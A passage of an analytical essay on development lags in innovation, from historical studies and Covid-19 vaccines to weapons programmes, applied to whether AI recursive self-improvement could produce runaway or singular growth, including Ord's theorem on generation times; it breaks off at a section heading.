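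An earlier study by Gellman found an average of 7.2 years for innovations based on academic research between 1953 and 1973. This suggests that the lag hardly changed, but the two studies measured it differently. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before an innovation, while Gellman's average could include longer lags. When a product depended on several findings, Mansfield also measured from the last of them. Both choices shorten his figure, so they could have hidden a lengthening of the lag more easily than a shortening.

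The average also depends on which companies take part. In Mansfield's data, each extra billion dollars of a company's yearly sales was associated with a lag about 0.4 years longer, and metals companies took 5.7 years longer than others of the same size. A survey with more large companies or metals companies would have found a longer average lag even if no company had become slower.

Lags that end with a patent application are not directly comparable to lags that end with a product, because a company may apply for a patent long before it sells anything. CERN's suppliers took five to eight years from the start of their business relationship to apply for one. That is about as long as Mansfield's lag from an academic finding to a product, even though it ends at an earlier stage, probably because a supplier may not yet have had an idea to develop when the relationship began. Since the two lags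 start from different events, neither can be treated as a stage of the other.

### Waiting for someone to have the idea

In 2026 the writer Brian Potter studied a different kind of delay, the time between when an invention first became feasible and when someone actually made it. He examined 166 inventions with the help of Claude, an AI language model. *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that most came fairly soon after they became possible, but a few came very late, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

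"Fairly soon" can still mean many years. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines became available around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later. That gap is longer than the average development lag in Enos's list, although the post describes the Wrights as only just behind the earliest date.

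Potter's gap and the development lag can overlap or be separate. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The science and technology behind it existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Those decades count towards Potter's gap but not towards the development lag, which starts only when someone has the idea. When an idea is ahead of its time, as Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer was, the development lag begins long before the invention is feasible, while Potter's gap begins only once it is feasible.

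Potter found shorter gaps for twentieth-century inventions. The shortening may be real, since more people were looking for new ideas and could learn more easily what others had done. But truncation affects his list too. An invention that became possible in 1976 cannot have a gap of more than 50 years, and anything that has been possible since then but hasn't been thought of yet is missing from the list.

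The results also depend on the model's estimates of when each invention became feasible. No archive records those dates, so the model has to estimate what engineers could have done with the materials and knowledge of the time. It may treat the parts an inventor happened to use as necessary when older ones would have worked, which would make the feasible date too late and the gap too short. Potter has published his prompt and the model's answers, so historians can check individual cases, but until they do, his figures are best treated as informed guesses.

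### Have lags been constant?

Graedel says that lags have not shortened, and presents Rosegger's evidence under the heading "No shortening of stochastic variation", which seems to mean that lags vary at random without a downward trend. Enos's refining processes, the Battelle cases and the two surveys of academic research all fit that description. Lynn's study is the main evidence that lags have shortened, and it suggests that any shortening came mostly from companies taking up discoveries sooner.

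But failing to find a trend doesn't show that lags are constant. Enos's lags vary so much that a large change could go unnoticed in a sample of only 35 inventions. If we divided them into two equal groups, the groups' average lags could differ by up to about 11 years by chance alone, using the usual margin of two standard errors. The average lag could have halved, from 14 years to 7, and we couldn't tell from his data.

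The lists are also old. The last invention in Enos's list reached the market in 1953, and the latest date in the textbook's is 1982, so the lists contain hardly any software and nothing from the internet age. The best recent record is for drugs, which have steadily taken eight years to go from clinical trials to approval, but it covers only one part of the lag in a heavily regulated industry.

It is therefore plausible that the average development lag for major physical inventions stayed roughly constant over much of the twentieth century, but nobody has established this. Even a constant average would not show that there is a ceiling on technological change, because that requires a minimum lag, and some lags are much shorter than the average. Enos's average of 13.6 years includes Freon, which took one year, and four inventions that took three years each.

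## Why does development take time, and how far can it be compressed?

How short a development lag could be depends on what happens during it, so Enos's average of 13.6 years doesn't show the minimum. Some steps, such as watching volunteers for side effects, take a fixed amount of time. Much of the rest is waiting for a missing component, for money, or for one result before anyone will pay for the next step. Money and effort can remove much of this waiting. Faster thinking helps less than one might expect, unless it also reduces the number of tests.

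### The parts of a lag

The table divides a lag into six parts and gives a rough view of what can shorten each one.

| Part of the lag | More people | More money | More intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing technologies | Yes, if they work on the missing technology | Yes, in the same way | Sometimes, by finding a substitute |
| Thinking and design | Up to a point | Mostly by paying for people and computers | Yes |
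| Building | Up to a point | Yes, through more equipment and an earlier start | A little, through designs that are easier to make |
| Testing | A little | Yes, if tests can run side by side | Yes, if fewer designs fail |
| Approval | Yes, if the regulator is short of staff | Only by paying for staff or better evidence | A little, through clearer evidence |
| Waiting for money or demand | No | Yes for money, rarely for demand | Sometimes, by spotting a use sooner |

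A missing technology can hold up a good idea for decades. Among the nine Battelle cases that Klein reprinted, the videotape recorder took six years and the heart pacemaker 32. A pacemaker that fits inside the body needs small, low-power electronics, and the transistor did not exist until 1947, more than halfway through those 32 years. More doctors working on pacemakers in the 1930s probably would not have produced an implantable one.

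Waiting for money can take longer than the technical work. In Frank Lynn's earliest group of innovations, this wait averaged 30 of the 37 years. A cleverer company might have seen the commercial potential sooner, but customers are harder to hurry because they may not want the product until their circumstances change.

It is hard to say how much of a typical lag is spent thinking, but there are figures for cost. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) asked 50 American and 50 similar Japanese companies how they divided the cost of a new product introduced in 1985.

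| Stage | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% | 14% |
| Product specifications | 8% | 7% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% | 16% |
| Tooling, equipment and factories | 23% | 44% |
| Start-up of manufacturing | 17% | 10% |
| Start-up of marketing | 17% | 8% |

Research and specifications, the stages that most clearly consist of thinking, made up 26% of the cost in the United States and 21% in Japan. Their shares of the time may be quite different, because a factory can be expensive but quick to build. Engineers also think during the later stages, and researchers spend part of the first stage on experiments.

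### Speeding up only part of a project

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that making one part of a computation faster has a limited effect on the whole. The same arithmetic applies to a development project whose steps follow one another. If a share *p* of the time goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

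A ten-year project might consist of three years of thinking and seven of testing. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 100, so the project goes only about 1.4 times faster. The three years of thinking shrink to 11 days, but the seven years of testing remain. Even instant thinking would save only three years. Running every test in half the time, without speeding up the thinking, would save 3.5 years.

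If Mansfield's cost shares were also shares of time, a 100-fold speedup in research and specifications would make the average project about 1.3 times as fast in either country.

These results assume the amount of testing stays the same, but better thinking may reduce it. Suppose the seven years of testing consist of seven one-year trials because the first six designs fail. If the engineers understood the problem better, an earlier design might pass.

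| What changes | Thinking | Testing | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | None |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.03 years | 7 years | 7.03 years | 1.4 times |
| The fourth design also passes | 0.03 years | 4 years | 4.03 years | 2.5 times |
| The second design also passes | 0.03 years | 2 years | 2.03 years | 4.9 times |
| The first design also passes | 0.03 years | 1 year | 1.03 years | 9.7 times |

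Most of the possible gain therefore comes from avoiding failed tests. It may even be worth using some of the saved time to think more. At 100 times normal speed, six months of thinking equals 50 years at normal speed. If that much thought produced a design that passed its second trial, the project would take 2.5 years, a fourfold improvement.

Thinking can't replace every trial. Someone still has to run the last one, and engineers often learn things from failed tests that they could not have worked out in advance. A computer simulation of a drug, for example, depends on what biologists have already measured in real bodies.

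The engineers could instead test all seven designs at once, which would take one year and cost about as much as seven trials in a row. But they couldn't use what they learned from one failure to improve the next design. The seventh design in a sequence is usually better than the best of seven first attempts, so the team might finish the year with seven failures and have to start again.

### The cost of haste

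People can often finish a project sooner by spending more. Economists measure this tradeoff with an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when time falls by 1%. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied how cost depends on time for 29 product innovations, and why speeding up is more expensive for some than for others.

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs* estimates the same relationship for 20 projects in which companies set up factories abroad with American technology. Working faster raised the cost, and the elasticity was higher for large projects and for technologies that nobody had yet used commercially. The sample is small, and building a factory is only one part of development. But if the pattern is general, speeding up development raises costs most for new technologies, where a shorter lag would also matter most.

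A high elasticity makes large reductions in development time very expensive. If the elasticity were 1 at every speed, finishing a ten-year project in one year would cost ten times as much, and if it were 2, it would cost 100 times as much. Real projects are unlikely to have a constant elasticity, and at some point no further spending will shorten them.

Dierickx and Cool (1989) call this problem "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. In research, it means that spending a given amount each year for a certain time produces more know-how than spending twice as much each year for half the time. They compare it to a business degree, where students may learn less in one year than in two even if the school doubles every input except time.

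Dierickx and Cool say that crash research programmes are typically less effective than slower ones with the same total budget. They cite earlier work by Scherer and Mansfield for this and give no figures of their own. They mainly wanted to explain why companies can't quickly copy a rival's expertise, and they note that many kinds of expertise don't show this effect. Where the effect exists, faster development costs more but is still possible.

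Slow projects also cost money, since the company pays salaries and rent for longer. Better organisation could therefore make a badly organised project both faster and cheaper. Mansfield found that American companies took longer and spent more than Japanese ones to develop and introduce new products and processes. The American companies put the differences at 6% in time and 10% in cost, while the Japanese companies put them at 18% and 23%.

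The Japanese advantage came from products based on technology from outside the company. Japanese companies developed these in about 25% less time than products based on their own technology, and at about half the cost. American companies took almost as long with outside technology as with their own. According to Mansfield, the Americans spent heavily on marketing such products, while the Japanese were more likely to adapt the technology and make it cheaper to produce. Better methods can therefore save time without raising costs. The 25% saving is close to the 30% that thinking 100 times faster would save in the ten-year example.

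Extra people can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called this an oversimplification. Newcomers need training from colleagues who are already busy, and bigger teams need more coordination. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may have to talk to each other, or 10 pairs for 5 people and 1,225 for 50.

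Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left when their manager adds ten more. The newcomers need two months of training, which takes up half of the original team's time. After two months, only half of the remaining work is done. All twenty people then need another two weeks to finish, so the project ends two weeks later than it would have without the newcomers.

If the project had had five months left, the same newcomers would have cut that to four, even with the time lost to training. Brooks's rule therefore applies best to the end of a project, though doubling the team with five months left would still have saved only a fifth of the time.

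### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of a compressed development lag. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to the US Government Accountability Office, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies developed the COVID-19 vaccines. They began research in January 2020 and had started the first clinical trials by the end of March. On 15 May, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed to speed up the work, and the programme eventually supported six vaccines. In December, the FDA authorised two of them for emergency use, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna. Americans received the first doses on 14 December.

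Companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps they normally take in order. Clinical trials usually have three phases, each with more volunteers than the last. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, though each first collected early safety results from a small group. At least three of the six companies began testing in people before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from similar vaccines. One company could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies.

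They also spent less time between steps. One company said that reviewing the phase 2 results before starting phase 3 might normally take six months, but this time it took three weeks. Another company chose a dose that seemed safe and likely to succeed without looking for the smallest one that would work, and accepted that this might be more than people needed.

Vaccine companies usually avoid working like this because it is financially risky. Two of them told GAO that they normally go step by step, partly to avoid paying for an expensive trial before they know whether it is likely to succeed. Some of the usual ten years therefore comes from companies trying to save money.

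In 2020, the government took on part of that risk. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It supported three types of vaccine in case one type failed, and companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, even though the doses would be worthless if the vaccine failed. Only part of the $13 billion paid for speed, since making and distributing hundreds of millions of doses would have been expensive at any pace.

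Covid-19 vaccines took different amounts of time to develop, despite the money and urgency behind them. By January 2021, the FDA had authorised two vaccines, both based on a type of technology that no licensed vaccine had used before. The vaccine from Sanofi and GSK used a proven type but had still not reached phase 3 trials.

Some of the delay was unavoidable. The two authorised vaccines needed two doses, 21 or 28 days apart, and the FDA based its decision on a typical follow-up of two months after the second dose. Together these took almost three months, about a quarter of the 11 months of development. Even if everything else had been instant, development would have been only about four times faster.

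The companies also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, and the pandemic made this wait much shorter. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections among 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers. If 0.5% of them become infected each month, the trial takes two months. If the disease is ten times rarer, the trial takes 20 months, or needs ten times as many volunteers to finish in two.

Even the two months of follow-up were shorter than normal. For a full licence, the FDA typically expects at least six months of safety data from everyone in the study, although most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. It authorised the vaccines on less evidence because of the emergency, and the trials continued afterwards. A regulator can shorten a lag this way only by accepting more uncertainty.

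Most of the work on the underlying technology also came before those 11 months. Both authorised vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccines' mRNA causes the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. By 1990, researchers had injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it caused less unwanted inflammation.

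Measured from 1990, mRNA vaccines had a development lag of about 30 years. The 11 months were the time needed to adapt an existing method to a new virus. Other companies also built on earlier work. Janssen, for example, reused the method from its Ebola vaccine. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their methods had helped with steps normally required for each new vaccine.

The comparison with ten years therefore exaggerates how much time haste can save, but the vaccines still show that a lag can be mostly waiting. Anyone who treated all the usual years of testing as fixed would have thought 11 months impossible. Amdahl's formula assumes that steps happen one after another, and the companies saved time by overlapping them.

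Production was harder to speed up. At one factory, supplies that were usually ready to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks to arrive because global demand was so high. By the end of January 2021, the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to deliver by the end of March.

### Weapons programmes

American weapons programmes have had far more money than the vaccines but have saved much less time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Department of Defense's most expensive programmes, which have a combined budget of more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 75 programmes in the department's main group, 43 have delivered a first usable version, taking an average of 11 years. Another 17 have not yet delivered one but have published a date, and they expect to take an average of about 12.4 years.

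The measured period ends when some military units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, which is close to what innovation means here. But it begins when the programme starts, perhaps years after the weapon was conceived, so the full development lag is longer.

The higher figure for unfinished programmes does not prove that lags are growing, because slow programmes stay unfinished for longer and so make up a larger share of any such list. GAO considers the difference minimal. But the 149 months are a forecast, and GAO expects further delays. It also reports that the average expected time for the whole group has risen since the previous year to just over 12 years, excluding six programmes that have yet to set a new date. Some of that rise may come from changes in which programmes are in the group.

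Some military programmes are cancelled or cut back after years of development. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its planned Constellation frigates from 20 to two after more than five years. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of procurement recommended cancelling it.

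GAO attributes much of the delay to how the department works. Programmes fix their requirements years in advance, develop hardware and software separately, and go through a long series of stages. Successful companies tend to release a basic version early and improve it in later versions. The long averages are therefore good evidence that lags can stay long despite enormous spending, but weak evidence that modern weapons have to take 12 years.

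Programmes also take longer when they depend on technologies that are not ready. The department has a faster route that is meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 relied on such technologies. The Army did not identify the new technologies its XM30 combat vehicle depended on until seven years after the programme joined the faster route, and several turned out to be immature. Starting early on the rest of a design saves little time if the vehicle then has to wait for one component.

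The F-15EX fighter was quicker, reaching full production within five years. Its most important technologies were ready when it joined the faster route, and it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Like the mRNA vaccines, it was quick partly because engineers had done much of the work decades before.

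## How short must the lags become for recursive self-improvement to run away?

Recursive self-improvement could run away even if each round took a month or so, as long as the gain per round was large enough. Only singular growth, in which capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, would require rounds to shorten towards zero. Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion predict singular growth, partly because they leave out delays.

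### The model without delays

The usual model is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

Here *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* describes how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the amount it gains each year, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the percentage rate falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, the percentage rate climbs so quickly that *A* becomes infinite in a finite time.

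The table shows the level of a system that starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 100% a year.

| *r* | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 (infinite after 2 years) |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | – |

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Researchers who use the model usually expect it to break down before the date when it predicts infinite capability, but think it may fit well until then.

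World population followed a curve like this for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an *r* of 2. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, several researchers fitted curves in which population becomes infinite at a fixed date, but actual population has not followed them since 1970.

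Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied a similar model to AI software in Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI systems do all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers. Later doublings need more papers, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

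The outcome depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Eth and Davidson also call this *r*, but it is a different quantity from the exponent, so it is clearer to call it *q*. If *E* is the total research done so far, the level of software, *S*, is proportional to *E*^*q*. One more unit of research then adds an amount proportional to *E*^(*q* − 1), which is the same as *S*^(1 − 1/*q*). AI systems do research at a rate proportional to *S*, so software improves at a rate proportional to

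*S* × *S*^(1 − 1/*q*) = *S*^(2 − 1/*q*).

The exponent *r* is therefore 2 − 1/*q*. It is 1 when *q* is 1 and rises with *q*, reaching 1.5 when *q* is 2, so growth is singular whenever *q* is above 1.

Ord gets the exponent from a standard model of economic growth, in which *r* = 1 + λ − β. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is singular if λ is larger than β. Without duplication, this is the same as Eth and Davidson's condition.

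Estimates of *q* are rough. For image recognition, the research group Epoch found a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought suggests 1 to 4 for AI software, but lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers' computing power for experiments grew every year. That range extends both above and below 1, so we can't tell whether growth would be singular even without delays.

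None of these equations contains a delay. In the example with papers, the second AI researcher starts work as soon as the second paper is finished, although in reality someone might first have to train a new model. Forethought argues separately that training time would probably slow an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out singular growth

In August 2026, Ord reworked the model so that improvement comes in separate rounds. In each round, AI systems help develop a better system, which can help with the next round only once it is ready.

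If every round of self-improvement takes six months, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. The same is true if the rounds vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum, even one second.

The difference from the continuous model can be enormous. In the earlier example, where each round adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 2 to 1,806 in three rounds. If capability instead grew continuously at a rate equal to its square per round, it would become infinite halfway through the first round.

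Sandberg describes a similar correction to the population curves. A later model allows for the time human reproduction takes, and its population never becomes infinite. This delay doesn't fully explain why growth has slowed since 1970, because people have also chosen to have fewer children.

Growth can be super-exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, but in the continuous model this is a narrow special case. If capability grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*, for example, a system that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than an exponent above 1, because he did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, no super-exponential growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

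### Ord's theorem

For singular growth, rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total length stays finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds would fit into ten years and about 270 million into twenty, but the number in any finite period is finite. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

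Ord proves that growth in this model is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the generation times have a finite total but capability stays below some level, even infinitely many rounds will not take it past that level. If the total is finite and capability grows without limit, every finite level is reached in some round, and all the rounds finish before a fixed date.

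A very large gain per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the round, and each round multiplies capability by 2^*A*. This growth is not singular, meaning that capability doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Growth is singular in another example, where each round adds only 1/*n* to capability but the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

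But singular growth can be much slower in practice. If both processes start at 1 and their first rounds take a year, the first reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. By then the second has reached only about 3. It is still only at about 400 after 99 years, then becomes infinite after about 100.6. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how much AI will change in the next few years.

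The theorem also helps to assess Forethought's reply that training runs could approach zero length as long as each one is somewhat shorter than the last. Shortening each run doesn't guarantee this, since runs of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 months could go on shortening for ever without getting below one month. Even if they did approach zero, they might do so too slowly for singular growth.

### Why doubling time is the wrong measure

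People often measure AI progress by its doubling time. If a round of improvement takes *T* years and multiplies capability by *g*, the doubling time is *T*/log₂(*g*) years.

Two processes with the same doubling times can grow very differently. In the first, each round doubles capability, and the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so capability becomes infinite after four years. In the second, every round takes two years, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are again two years, one year, six months and three months, but after four years only two rounds are complete and capability has grown eightfold.

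A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is singular either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would still be finite on every date.

More generally, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on all later rounds. Rounds might shorten by 20% each time for years and then stop shortening. Ord still counts strong returns to research as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks people should also ask how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

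### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The series of two years, one year and six months comes from Ord's account of a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. When the computers are twice as fast, the AI systems do that work in half the time, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series ends after four years.

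In Solomonoff's own equations, as Sandberg presents them, the timing of the singularity also depends on how much people spend on AI. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and faster as AI adds to the number of researchers. If a year's spending initially buys as much AI labour as the whole existing community of computer scientists, the singularity comes after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, which is less than five times as long as with full spending.

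The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that endless rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time without exponential growth in speed. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, rounds shorten to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth of the original time, and so on. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. But if the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

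These models assume that faster computers shorten the whole round. But if AI speeds up only the design work, the time needed to build and test new chips stays the same. Suppose design takes one of the original two years, and building and testing take the other. The rounds then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, approaching but never reaching one year. After four years computers are four times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast as in the models. Their speed grows by 41% a year at first, and that rate rises towards a limit of 100% a year.

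This is Amdahl's argument again, and it rules out singular growth even when the fixed part of a round is tiny. But growth could still be fast enough to worry most people. If only 1% of the original two years could not be shortened, rounds would get down to about a week. Computers would then double in speed about 50 times a year, becoming about a million billion times as fast within a year.

### A worked example

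Suppose each round makes AI 1.5 times as capable, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. The rounds take 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on. They add up to 6/0.2 = 30 months, so if they keep shortening at this rate, infinitely many fit into two and a half years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first nine rounds are unaffected, because the ninth still takes slightly more than a month. They finish after 26 months, when AI is about 38 (1.5^9) times as capable as at the start. After that, every round takes one month. The table compares both cases with rounds that always take six months.

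| Time | Always 6 months | Shortening to 1 month | Shortening without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.25 times | 2.25 times | 2.25 times |
| 24 months | 5.1 times | 17 times | 17 times |
| 26 months | 5.1 times | 38 times | 38 times |
| 28 months | 5.1 times | 86 times | 130 times |
| 29 months | 5.1 times | 130 times | 438 times |
| 30 months | 7.6 times | 195 times | Infinite |
| 42 months | 17 times | 25,000 times | – |

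For the first 26 months, nobody could tell from the results whether rounds have a minimum length. After that, the minimum keeps capability from reaching infinity in a finite time, but capability still grows about 130-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold if every round takes six months.

The minimum length of a round matters much more than how quickly rounds shorten towards it. With the same gain per round, a minimum of three months would limit growth to about 5-fold a year, while a minimum of one week would allow more than a billionfold a year.

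Rounds don't have to shorten if the gains get larger. Suppose every round takes six months, but the first multiplies capability by 1.5, the second by 1.5², the third by 1.5³ and so on. After 30 months AI is 438 times as capable, more than in the case with the one-month minimum. But the fifth round alone would have to multiply capability by 7.6, and continually increasing the gains may well be harder than shortening the rounds.

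### How short is short enough?

Whether recursive self-improvement has "run away" depends partly on the definition, so the table lists several growth rates and the longest round that would produce each, if the gain per round stays the same.

| Gain per round | Growth of 2 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 1,000 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 50 days | 15 days | 5 days |
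| 1.5 times | 7 months | 64 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 1 year | 110 days | 37 days |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1 year | 4 months |

The average invention in Enos's list took 13.6 years to develop. If each AI system took that long, and work on it couldn't start until the previous one was finished, even tenfold gains from each system would produce growth of only about 18% a year. Growth could be very fast if each system took a few months and brought a large gain, or took a few weeks and brought quite a modest one.

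None of the rates in the table is accelerating, though, as growth in an intelligence explosion would be. For growth to accelerate, the rounds must be getting shorter or the gains larger. Ord expects that if there is an explosion, it may go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
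3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit, and growth slows down.

In the worked example, the second phase lasts for the first 26 months, and then the third begins. Growth during the second phase would look very much like the start of singular growth.

A one-time speed-up could also make progress dangerously fast, without singular or even super-exponential growth. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up, after which AI goes through the same stages as it would have with human researchers, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Safety researchers, governments and AI companies would have much less time to understand each new system before a better one replaced it. If the gain per round stayed the same, six-month rounds would have to shrink to about 18 days.

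The argument from development lags is therefore right to rule out singular growth, though for a simpler reason than its defenders usually give. Lags can shrink and still prevent it, as long as they stay above some positive minimum. But even constant lags allow super-exponential growth, and lags that shrink to a low minimum allow an explosion.

### Objections

Ord published his paper on 28 August 2026, and there don't seem to be any published replies yet. He raises several of the main difficulties himself.

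Companies work on several models at once and constantly improve their training methods, chips and tools, so AI development does not come in neat rounds. But Ord shows that an equation with a continuous delay leads to a similar result. In that equation, the speed of progress at each moment depends on how capable AI was a fixed time earlier.

For example, suppose capability has always been 1 and now starts growing at a yearly rate equal to the square of its level one year earlier. It reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two and 13.3 after three. Without the delay, it would become infinite after one year. The delay keeps it finite because growth during any year depends only on levels from the year before, which were finite. In this model, that remains true however much work overlaps, as long as an improvement always takes some minimum time to help produce the next.

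Some ways of improving AI take much longer than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The delays are shortest for software and longest for chip production. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the tools and instructions around a model, to decades, for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips.

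A single average generation time can be misleading when these loops depend on one another. Suppose software improves 1.5-fold every month, but only until it is ten times as good as it was when the current chips came out. New chips arrive every two years, run twice as fast and allow another tenfold gain in software. Software reaches its limit in about six months and then stops improving until the next chips arrive. Capability grows 20-fold every two years, or about 4.5-fold a year on average, and even instant software improvements wouldn't raise that average. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements in this way if the rest of AI development stays the same.

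But the slowest loop doesn't always set the pace, because how much each loop can achieve without the others matters as much as how long it takes. If software could improve a millionfold on existing chips, an enormous intelligence explosion could happen before anyone needed new ones.

The choice of scale, which also affected Lienhard's rates, is a deeper problem. There is no agreed way to measure whether one AI system is 1.5 times as capable as another, and the worked example's exponential progress with monthly rounds would be steady on a logarithmic scale. Twelve rounds a year is six times as many as two regardless of how capability is measured, but a figure such as "130-fold a year" means little without a definition of what has grown.

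Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. If a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and the generation times are the same on both scales. Ord notes that super-exponential growth does depend on the choice, since a quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not.

Some scales can still create a singularity when nothing very dramatic happens. Suppose the share of tasks an AI system gets wrong falls steadily and reaches zero on a certain date. The average time between its mistakes then becomes infinite, but the only change is that the system now does these tasks perfectly. Ord says a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a similar problem. It estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. If that length became infinite, AI might still learn more slowly than people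 or be less creative.

Physical limits also prevent any such quantity from growing forever, so one might object that asking whether growth would be singular is pointless. A given number of chips limits what even the best possible software can do, and AI may run out of useful training data long before software reaches that limit. Flaws in the systems that began the process might also stop growth earlier.

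How much this matters depends on how high the limits are. In the worked example with a one-month minimum, a limit of ten times the starting level would stop growth in less than two years, when rounds still took about two months. A limit of a million times the starting level would let growth continue for more than four years, with monthly rounds for about half of that time. Forethought thinks the limits may be far above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People were probably just the first animals clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible, and current training methods seem to use much more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show how much.

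Because the minimum generation time matters so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds currently take, especially the main stages of training.

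## How long are the lags in AI development now?

AI companies can improve the software around a model in a day or less, but they need about three months to train a leading model from scratch, and chipmakers need years to build a new factory. Developing a new generation of leading models probably takes from a few months to more than a year. Outsiders can't estimate this more exactly because AI companies rarely publish how long each stage takes.

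### The three feedback loops

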